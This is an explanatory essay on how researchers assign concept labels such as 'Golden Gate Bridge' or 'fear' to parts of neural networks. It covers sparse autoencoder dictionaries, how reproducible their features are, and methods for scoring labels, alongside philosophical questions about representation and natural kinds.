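# Deciding which concept a neural network's internal representation stands for, and whether natural-kind criteria apply to artificial kinds

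## What a concept label claims about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the parts and processes inside trained neural networks that produce their behaviour. Researchers label what they find, calling one part of a network "legal text" and another "truth" or "fear". Other people then use these labels to explain an output, to watch a system for signs of deception, or to argue about whether a chatbot has emotions. Experiments can partly settle whether a label is correct, but the answer also depends on what the researcher means by it. Two older parts of philosophy are relevant to that question: the theory of representation, which is about what makes one thing stand for another, and the theory of natural kinds, which is about which groupings follow divisions in the world.

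One such label is "Golden Gate Bridge", which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave to a component of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They had split the model's internal activity into about 34 million learned components, and this one responded most strongly to passages that mention the bridge. It responded more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. It also responded to pictures, and to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When the researchers set the component to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to speak of itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

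The label "bridge" may be true if the component is active when a text concerns the bridge, or it may also require the model to rely on the component whenever it deals with the bridge. Nobody would say that the component is a bridge, but some people would say that a component labelled "fear" is fear, or a part of it, when it is active.

### Networks, directions and probes

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. In ordinary training nobody specifies what a given neuron should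 stand for, so interpreters have to find out afterwards.

For each piece of text, a layer produces a list of activations, a = (a₁, a₂, …), which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a pattern v across many neurons, and the sum v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … measures how strongly the current activity shows the pattern. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. The Golden Gate Bridge component corresponds to a direction across many neurons. Templeton and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction in that learned list is a dictionary feature.

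A sparse autoencoder finds unlabeled directions in a network's activations, and the interpreter has to name them. To train a probe, a researcher chooses the concept first. For fear, the researcher collects texts in which a character is frightened and texts in which nobody is, records the activations for both, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier still succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about fear in a form that is easy to extract.

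### Vehicle and content

Researchers usually call the things they label "features", but they use the word both for parts of a network and for the things those parts respond to. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, weights connect features to one another, so features must be inside the network. The same paper also describes neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, which are parts of dogs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly treats a feature as something a neuron responds to, such as the colour red, but it also calls curve detectors a feature, and those are inside the network.

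Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the vehicle is a direction in the activations of a middle layer, and the content is the bridge, if the label is right.

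Distinguishing vehicles from content also separates two lines of research. In Williams's example, whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Questions about vehicles include which layer contains the curve detectors and whether single neurons or directions detect the curves. A researcher can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content, because an experiment may show beyond doubt that a certain direction drives a model's answers but leave open what the direction stands for. There is also no settled theory of what determines content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists four candidates: a vehicle's relation to inputs, to the outputs it helps to produce, to training examples, and to other vehicles.

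Even when "feature" refers to a vehicle, it can mean several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the components of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour). It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### What a part must do to represent a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. A concept lets a person sort things, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably what counts as one. It also lets a person perform tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen before. Learning a concept is a matter of degree, since she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative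 ones.

His two conditions match these roles. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if

- U is active when the model receives instances of C (coactivation), and
- deleting or altering U removes or alters what C does in the model's predictions (functional role).

For example, a part of a network that represents addition is active on every addition, and without it the network fails at sums it could do before. Freiesleben uses "represent" in the sense that m represents mass in Newton's law of gravitation, so a network can meet both conditions without having a mind.

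A part can also meet one condition and fail the other. Freiesleben discusses an image classifier in which as many as 37 units respond to aeroplanes. In a follow-up experiment he also discusses, removing units that respond to a concept reduced performance on the class concerned by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He takes the small losses as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts they respond to. The losses would also be small if the network spread a concept over very many units, a possibility he allows for.

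Templeton and colleagues set themselves similar tests for the bridge label. They wanted to show that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the feature has relevant effects on behaviour. Specificity differs from coactivation, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. A component that responded to one mention of the bridge in ten, and never to anything else, would have perfect specificity and poor coactivation. Templeton and colleagues found coactivation harder to measure rigorously, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check on it. The intervention they describe for the bridge is a very large increase in the feature's activation. It shows that the direction can move the model's output towards the bridge, but not that the model needs the direction to answer an ordinary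 question about San Francisco.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the concept's presence or expression and is causally relevant to it. By that standard, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's list is a feature for a concept only if it meets both conditions. A feature also need not be the only structure that represents its concept. In the survey's example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may capture only part of how the model represents refusal.

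### Three claims in one label

An interpreter who labels a direction "fear" may be making any of three claims. The tracking claim is that the direction is active when the concept of fear applies. The representation claim is that the network uses the direction to represent that concept. The same-kind claim is that the network's state is itself an instance of fear.

Tracking can succeed without a network. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to occur with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in short stories that convey an emotion without naming it. Across twelve emotions, the averages distinguished one emotion's stories from the rest with a score of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There is no later stage that could treat the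 average as an emotion and act on it, so the averages tracked emotions without representing them. This undercuts the inference from a successful probe alone to a representation. However, language models beat the word vectors on several of Barenholtz's comparisons, and the study doesn't address evidence from interventions.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction for both brains and artificial networks. A linear probe can show that a state carries information in an accessible form, but not that anything downstream uses it. They also point out that a state that merely carries information cannot be wrong. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If the area only carries information, it correctly indicates "face or face-like object". Its response to a socket is a mistake only if we assume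 the area's task is to find people. The Golden Gate Bridge component's weak responses to other landmarks can be read in the same two ways. The component may represent the bridge, in which case the weak responses are errors or signs of low confidence. Or its content may be somewhat wider than the label, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues themselves raise.

A network may use a direction to represent something other than what the label names, so use does not establish the representation claim either. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that directions labelled as emotions may instead track the situations that people describe in emotional language, such as being under pressure with few options left. A direction that tracked this situation would still respond to stories of desperation, and would change the network's behaviour when researchers pushed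 it, even though the emotion label was wrong.

Suppose the representation claim for fear holds, as some evidence suggests. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled "afraid", that is active on a message from someone whose phone is nearly dead while a burglar is trying to enter their flat, even though the message never mentions fear. They report that emotion directions of this kind also influence the model's behaviour, but deny that this implies any felt emotion. They compare the model to an author writing a character, and an author can use the concept of fear while feeling calm.

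In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reject the same-kind claim for reasons unrelated to feeling. When a person is frightened, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of fear rather than consequences of it. They find no comparable reorganisation in Claude, whose computation keeps the same structure on every pass regardless of the activation along its emotion directions. They do not object to a non-biological substrate, since they argue that a group under threat can show collective fear without having a single body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts and falls short of showing complete artificial emotions. Templeton and colleagues caution similarly, about the deception-related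 features they found, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

However, the same-kind claim does not depend on the representation claim. A mouse can presumably be afraid without having the concept of fear. A network could in principle be in a fear-like state that doesn't correspond to any direction labelled "fear", so searching for the concept is a poor way to determine whether the network is in that state.

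### Three questions about natural kinds

Saying that a network's state is of the same kind as a human one assumes that there is a kind to which both belong. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world, independently of human goals, so what is true of the members we have examined is a good guide to the rest. The usual examples are the chemical elements and the elementary particles. If one sample of copper conducts electricity, we can infer that other samples will too, but we can't make such inferences about a grouping like "things on this desk". Philosophers disagree about why natural kinds support these inferences.

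For any label, one can ask whether the thing represented is a natural kind. Gold is a good candidate. Courts and legislatures set the boundaries of "legal text", and the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, not a kind. We settle such cases with chemistry or law, and looking inside a network adds little. Some researchers have hoped to learn more from networks. Freiesleben notes that if networks that learn only to predict arrive at human categories, that would suggest that people also form their concepts by solving prediction tasks, without the inborn ability to find natural kinds that the philosopher W. V. Quine credited them with. He finds the evidence mixed, since image classifiers also rely on predictive textures that people do not use.

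We can also ask whether the network's own states, the vehicles that carry content, form a natural kind. If the curve detectors in several vision models have enough in common, a finding about some of them should hold for the others, and Elhage and colleagues observed that curve detectors reliably appear in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more general claim that different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns. Whether the vehicles form a natural kind does not follow from whether the contents do. Gold could be a natural kind even if every network encoded it differently, and networks could share a very regular vehicle for a conventional category such as legal text.

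The same-kind claim about fear asserts that a network state and a human state belong to one kind. Whether human fear is itself one kind is unsettled. Goldenberg and Gross cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, covering hundreds of brain-imaging studies, that found no consistent and specific pattern of brain regions for each emotion category. They use this finding to argue against applying emotion labels to networks. Human fear varies from person to person and from case to case, so a network direction that is the same every time looks to them more like a learned word meaning than an emotion. If the many instances of human fear do form one kind, they are more likely to be united by their effects on attention, decision and action than by a shared neural signature, and a network state would have to match those effects to belong to the same kind.

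## Choosing which part of the network to label

A researcher who wants to use the label "legal text" must first decide which part of the network to attach it to. The usual candidates are a single neuron, a direction, a dictionary feature and a curved region of activation space. The choice matters because even a sensible label is false if the part it is attached to covers only half a concept, or three concepts at once.

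### Neurons, directions and superposition

Neurons most clearly belong to the network itself, because its design fixes them and no second algorithm has to find them. Recording every neuron in a layer also captures the layer's whole output. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active on court judgments, Korean text and lists of ingredients, neither "legal text" nor any other short label describes it accurately.

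The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit in the same plane at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose these three stand for law, sport and cooking. On a text about law alone, the sum v·a is 1 for the law direction and −½ for each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative values correctly picks out law. If law and sport both occur, the readings for law and sport are each only ½. If all three occur equally, the activations cancel out, leaving no trace of any of them. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions, and each neuron takes part in many of them, which would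 make it polysemantic.

A direction in a layer's activation space can pick out one of these features even when no single neuron can. A probe can find such a direction with little computation, but only for a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list all of a layer's feature directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are:

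f = σ(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

L = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

Here a is the layer's list of n activations. The encoder multiplies it by a weight matrix E, adds a list of constants b, and applies a function σ that sets negative or small values to zero. The result f is a list of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. Each entry fⱼ is the activation of dictionary feature j. The decoder multiplies f by a second matrix D and adds constants c to produce â, a reconstruction of a. Each column of D is the direction for one dictionary feature, and the columns together make up the dictionary.

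Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the loss L small. The term ‖a − â‖² is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, for example the sum of their activations, and λ sets its weight. Some designs add a term L_aux, with weight α, to reactivate features that have stopped responding.

This loss measures only how accurately and sparsely the dictionary features reconstruct activations, not whether they match human concepts or how later layers use the activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot separate them, no matter how long the training. If every contract in the training text mentioned a signature, "contract" and "signature" could end up as a single dictionary feature.

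### Splitting, absorption and compound features

The researcher chooses m, the size of the dictionary, and different sizes give different features. Leask and colleagues describe an example of this, called feature splitting, that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64 text. The label "base64" fits the single feature in the small dictionary but is too broad for any of the three in the larger one.

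In feature absorption, a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs that fit both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion", and the general feature may not activate on "lion". The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are. An interpreter who tests the label "starts with L" will then find poor coactivation, in Freiesleben's sense, even if the network treats "lion" like any other word that starts with L.

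The same penalty can also merge concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network encodes three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to represent them, with one colour feature and one shape feature active on each input. A larger dictionary can instead hold nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This is sparser because only one feature is active at a time, but the dictionary no longer has a separate feature for blue.

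### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts are ordered or cyclical. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that activations for the days of the week form a cycle when reconstructed from a group of GPT-2 dictionary features. The natural vehicle for such a concept is the whole cycle, with each position on it standing for a day, but sparse autoencoders can use only straight directions.

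In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. As they added features, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features shared the circle. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the circle early on. The researchers worry that common curves could use up features that would otherwise go to rarer concepts. In one simulation, with a single common curve and assumptions unfavourable to the autoencoder, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million distinct things. They leave open whether real networks behave this way.

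*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three ways a dictionary of features can represent a curve. It can give each point on the curve its own feature (shattering), use a few shared features as coordinates for the whole curve (compact capture), or cover the curve with features that partly overlap (dilution). The researchers observed dilution in real networks. On a curve for temperature, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate for their parts of the curve, but neither shows that those parts belong to a single temperature scale.

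How well a sparse autoencoder captures a shape compactly depends partly on how many features may be active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, with a dictionary of 512 features. Compact capture was best at about four active features per input. Goodfire also found that the whole structure can be recovered afterwards by grouping features according to how their activations depend on one another, then examining the space each group spans. This gives an interpreter a reason to label the group and to treat its members' labels as descriptions of regions within it.

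### Assumptions built into each design

Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in the function σ. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a JumpReLU autoencoder sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what each assumes about how a network encodes concepts.

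With ReLU and JumpReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. That condition fails if, for example, a network uses small values along a direction for one concept and large values for another. TopK features compete with each other, so they can also follow some boundaries that are not flat, if the concepts differ in angle. But TopK activates the same number of features on every input. This builds in the assumption that all concepts need the same number of dimensions, although there is evidence that one direction can encode truth while weekdays need a plane.

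None of the three designs allows for both complications. In experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed concepts that broke the autoencoders' assumptions. They also built a design called SpaDE that accounts for both complications, and report that it found concepts the others missed. An interpreter who finds no feature for "legal text" in a dictionary therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

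### Decomposing the same network again

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. If a dictionary lists the network's own parts, a new seed should give the same list in a different order. To check this, a researcher has to match the features of two dictionaries, usually by cosine similarity. For two directions v and w of length one, this is the dot product v·w, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

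As an invented example, take a layer with three dimensions and two dictionaries with three features each. An interpreter has labelled the features of the first dictionary:

| | w₁ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | w₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0) | w₃ = (0, −0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (1, 0, 0), "legal text" | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| u₂ = (0, 1, 0), "hot weather" | 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
| u₃ = (0, 0, 1), "cold weather" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

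Each feature may have only one partner, and we want the pairing with the highest total similarity. That pairing is u₁ with w₂, u₂ with w₁, and u₃ with w₃, for a total of 0.96 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.16. Although u₃ is more similar to w₁ (0.8) than to w₃ (0.6), pairing it with w₁ would leave u₂ with w₃ at −0.8, and the total would drop to 0.96. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the dictionaries share only "legal text".

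Yet u₂ and u₃ lie in the same plane as w₁ and w₃. An interpreter who saw only the second dictionary might label w₁ "weather", since it responds to both heat and cold, and w₃ "cold as opposed to hot". Both sets of labels are reasonable and describe the same plane with different axes.

Paulo and Belrose did this kind of matching at full scale. They trained two TopK autoencoders, with about 33,000 features each, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order for both and changed only the seed. They then matched the features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.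 Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained with different seeds on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test of how well it identifies the passages that activate the feature. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.27. So a good description of a feature is not evidence that a second run would produce it again.

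Larger autoencoder dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies with smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared.

Low overlap could mean that many of the autoencoder's features don't exist in the network, or that different runs represent the same structure with different axes, as in the weather example. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least some features. In a test with 100 known features, 80 had independent directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The independent features reappeared almost perfectly under new seeds, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. For features of this kind, the plane is a better thing to label than a single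 direction because only the plane is reproducible.

The amount of training data also affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on few activations with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. In one TopK-style dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data. An autoencoder that reproduces activations well may therefore still have features that would change with more data, so anyone who relies on a single feature has to check separately that it is reproducible.

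### Whether dictionary features are basic units

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionary features are canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

The researchers tested completeness by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there, and the researchers can swap it with its counterparts instead. Features whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make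 sure", and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and coarse categories don't account for all of their errors.

To test whether features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, treating the directions as activations. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 features and represented each direction with about four of them. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

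The completeness result is the stronger of the two. The meta autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not reduce to these parts. Related concepts can also have similar directions without being built from one another. Researchers would have to intervene on the parts to show that the network builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "Germany".

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, are more optimistic. They propose two criteria that a basic unit, which they call an atom, should meet, and both apply equally to neurons and dictionary features. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the units reproduce:

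R² = 1 − Σ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖² / Σ‖aᵢ − ā‖²

where aᵢ is the activation list for input i, âᵢ its reconstruction, and ā the average over all inputs. Stability concerns whether combinations of units can be confused with each other. If at most K units are active on any input, and μ is the greatest similarity between any two units, then each activation list has only one decomposition into K or fewer units whenever

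μ < 1/(2K − 1).

With five active units the similarity must stay below about 0.11, and with fifty, below about 0.01. Real dictionaries rarely satisfy this for every pair, so Hu and colleagues relax the condition. Their stability score q* is the largest fraction q for which the inequality holds when K is the number of active units that a fraction q of inputs do not exceed, and μ is the similarity that a fraction q of pairs do not exceed. They compute similarity with an inner product adapted to the units, because changing a layer's coordinates and adjusting the next layer to compensate changes the ordinary angles between directions but leaves the network's behavior exactly the same.

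By these criteria neurons have high fidelity and low stability, and existing public dictionaries mostly show the reverse. The researchers' own design, BiJumpReLU, has one threshold for positive and another for negative values. The scores below are averages over six layers of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, multiplied by 100:

| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
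| TopK (50 active features) | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Across 40 combinations of data, model and design, more stable units tended to respond to a single coherent pattern (rank correlation 0.71).

However, "stability" here describes the units within one dictionary, not whether training a second dictionary would produce the same units. Two quite different dictionaries could both score highly. A dictionary of about 221,000 features has some 24 billion pairs, so a relaxed score of 99.8 still allows roughly 50 million pairs to exceed the limit. Hu and colleagues prove that if atoms exist, a thresholded autoencoder with the right weights reproduces the activations exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights.

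Even atoms that did well on both criteria seldom matched a human concept one to one. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings down into elementary meanings. Only about 1% of these elementary meanings could be represented by a single atom, and most required more than six atoms from different layers. If this holds more widely, a label like "legal text" will usually belong to a group of features.

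### One correct decomposition or several

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a single correct decomposition. It assumes that every activation list is a sum of at most K directions, or features, from a fixed dictionary of M, and that the inputs activate every combination of K features in varying strengths. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

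In the coloured-shapes example, "blue square" features halve the number of active features without contradicting the theorem, because colour and shape there are either present or absent. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce all the mixtures. So the theorem's relevance to real networks depends partly on whether the strengths of their features vary independently.

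The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. In some hierarchies, such as geographical ones, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned at a still larger size. If that is typical, feature splitting is temporary, and a large enough dictionary contains both "base64" and its subdivisions.

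These results are more consistent with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear. The most frequently active features in their dictionaries tended to be shared by all nine seeds, and a larger dictionary would add rarer features on which seeds disagree. But a significant number of unshared features were also active often, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. Peng and colleagues also require a suitable limit on the number of active features, and nobody knows in advance which limit suits a real network.

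Williams and colleagues question the search for a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one. A neuron's firing is a simple step in some explanations, while others explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, which they call explanatory pluralism, feature splitting need not be a defect. A researcher who wants to remove base64 from a model's output might prefer the broad feature, while one who studies how the model decodes it might need the three narrow ones. Researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

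The case for a single decomposition would be stronger if dictionaries with different seeds, sizes, training texts and designs agreed on rare features as well as common ones. Researchers would also need an independent way to set the number of active features, because otherwise they could blame any disagreement on a bad setting. The case for pluralism would be stronger if dictionaries kept differing and each proved best for some purpose. In a modest example from Ghosh and colleagues, training on randomly chosen activations gave better reconstruction and did better on several intervention tests, while training on deliberately varied activations usually gave features that were easier to describe.

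Pluralism explains disagreement between seeds less well than it explains feature splitting. Two dictionaries of the same size and design, trained on the same data, do not serve different purposes, and a different random seed is no reason to prefer one set of labels. If the dictionaries differ only in their axes for a shared plane, the interpreter can label the plane. If a feature has no counterpart at all in a second run, its label describes one dictionary, and there is little reason yet to think it describes the network.

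## Proposing a label and scoring it against the part's activity

A label for a part of the network starts as a guess about what makes that part active. The interpreter reads passages on which the part is active, writes a short description, uses it to predict activity on new passages, and scores the predictions. Language models now do most of this work. *DECODE* (2026) notes that dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand.

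*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent version of the procedure:

1. Collect passages at every activation level. For each feature, the researchers take up to ten of the passages that activate it most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations, from the weakest to the strongest.
2. Write the label. A language model reads these passages and describes the feature in one sentence.
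3. Predict activity on new passages. A different model sees only the description and passages from separate articles. The feature is active on up to 50 of them, again from all four quarters, and inactive on another 50 chosen at random.
4. Score the predictions. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that the predicting model rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

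The researchers use two language models for this, and each tests the other's descriptions, so neither grades its own wording.

### Precision and recall

Suppose an interpreter labels a feature "legal text" and checks the label on 1,000,000 tokens of mixed writing. The numbers are invented:

| | Legal text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Feature inactive | 100 | 997,900 | 998,000 |
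| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of legal tokens on which the feature is active, 900/1,000 = 0.90. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that falls on legal tokens, 900/2,000 = 0.45. Recall measures what Freiesleben calls coactivation, and precision measures what Templeton and colleagues call specificity.

The twenty tokens with the strongest activation could all come from contracts and court judgments. But they are only 1% of the feature's active tokens, and the 1,100 that don't fit the label may have weaker activations and come from product manuals or formal letters. An interpreter who reads only the top twenty will think the label is perfect. Raising the threshold for "active" changes both precision and recall. If it left 500 active tokens, 480 of them legal, precision would rise to 0.96 and recall would fall to 0.48. Precision and recall therefore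 mean little unless the interpreter also reports the threshold.

The choice of test passages matters just as much. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores a label by the share of held-out passages on which the judging model is right. On the million tokens above, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 99.8% of the time. Testers avoid this problem by using similar numbers of active and inactive examples, or by averaging the accuracy on each (balanced accuracy). The "legal text" label fits 45% of the active tokens and almost none of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.72. If the active examples came only from the top of the activation range, the score would be close to 1.

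Random inactive examples rarely reveal that a label is too broad. For example, a corpus of one million tokens might contain 1,000 legal tokens, with a feature active on 100 of them, all from patent claims, and on no other tokens. The feature's recall for "legal text" would be only 0.10. But only 900 of the 999,900 inactive tokens are legal, so a random sample of 50 would include one less than 5% of the time, and the label would usually pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder passages, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

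### Labels from human-annotated images

Earlier methods started from concepts that people had already marked. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied image networks in which each unit produces a map of activations across the picture. They compared these maps with annotators' outlines of objects, parts, materials and other visual concepts in a collection of images.

For each unit k they chose a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image x and kept the region above the threshold, M(x). If L(x) is the region that annotators marked with concept c, the unit's score for that concept is its intersection over union, summed over images:

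IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The unit gets the label with the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04. In the invented "legal text" example, the same formula gives 900/2,100, or about 0.43.

Freiesleben objects that a threshold of 0.04 is very low and that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.30. The scores are low partly because a unit's active region covers only about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5%, a unit that never responds outside it can score at most 0.1. But if the concept also covers only 0.5%, a score of 0.04 means that about 92% of the active region lies outside it. The same score can therefore reflect low recall or low precision. In the original paper, Bau and colleagues noted that other thresholds change the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks, which supports comparisons between networks but not the label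 on any one unit.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether a label described most of the image patches that activated a unit, using only units that people had been able to interpret. In the highest layer tested, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attributed the 37% to the collection, which had too few words for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to a concept missing from the collection will get a poor label or none.

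In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply a similar comparison to dictionary features in vision models. They add pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute to test whether a feature's activation changes with its supposed concept. Enlarging the dictionary sometimes weakened this match.

### Concept activation vectors

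Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by choosing examples. To define "striped", the user trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell photographs of striped things from random photographs. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary. In some of the experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

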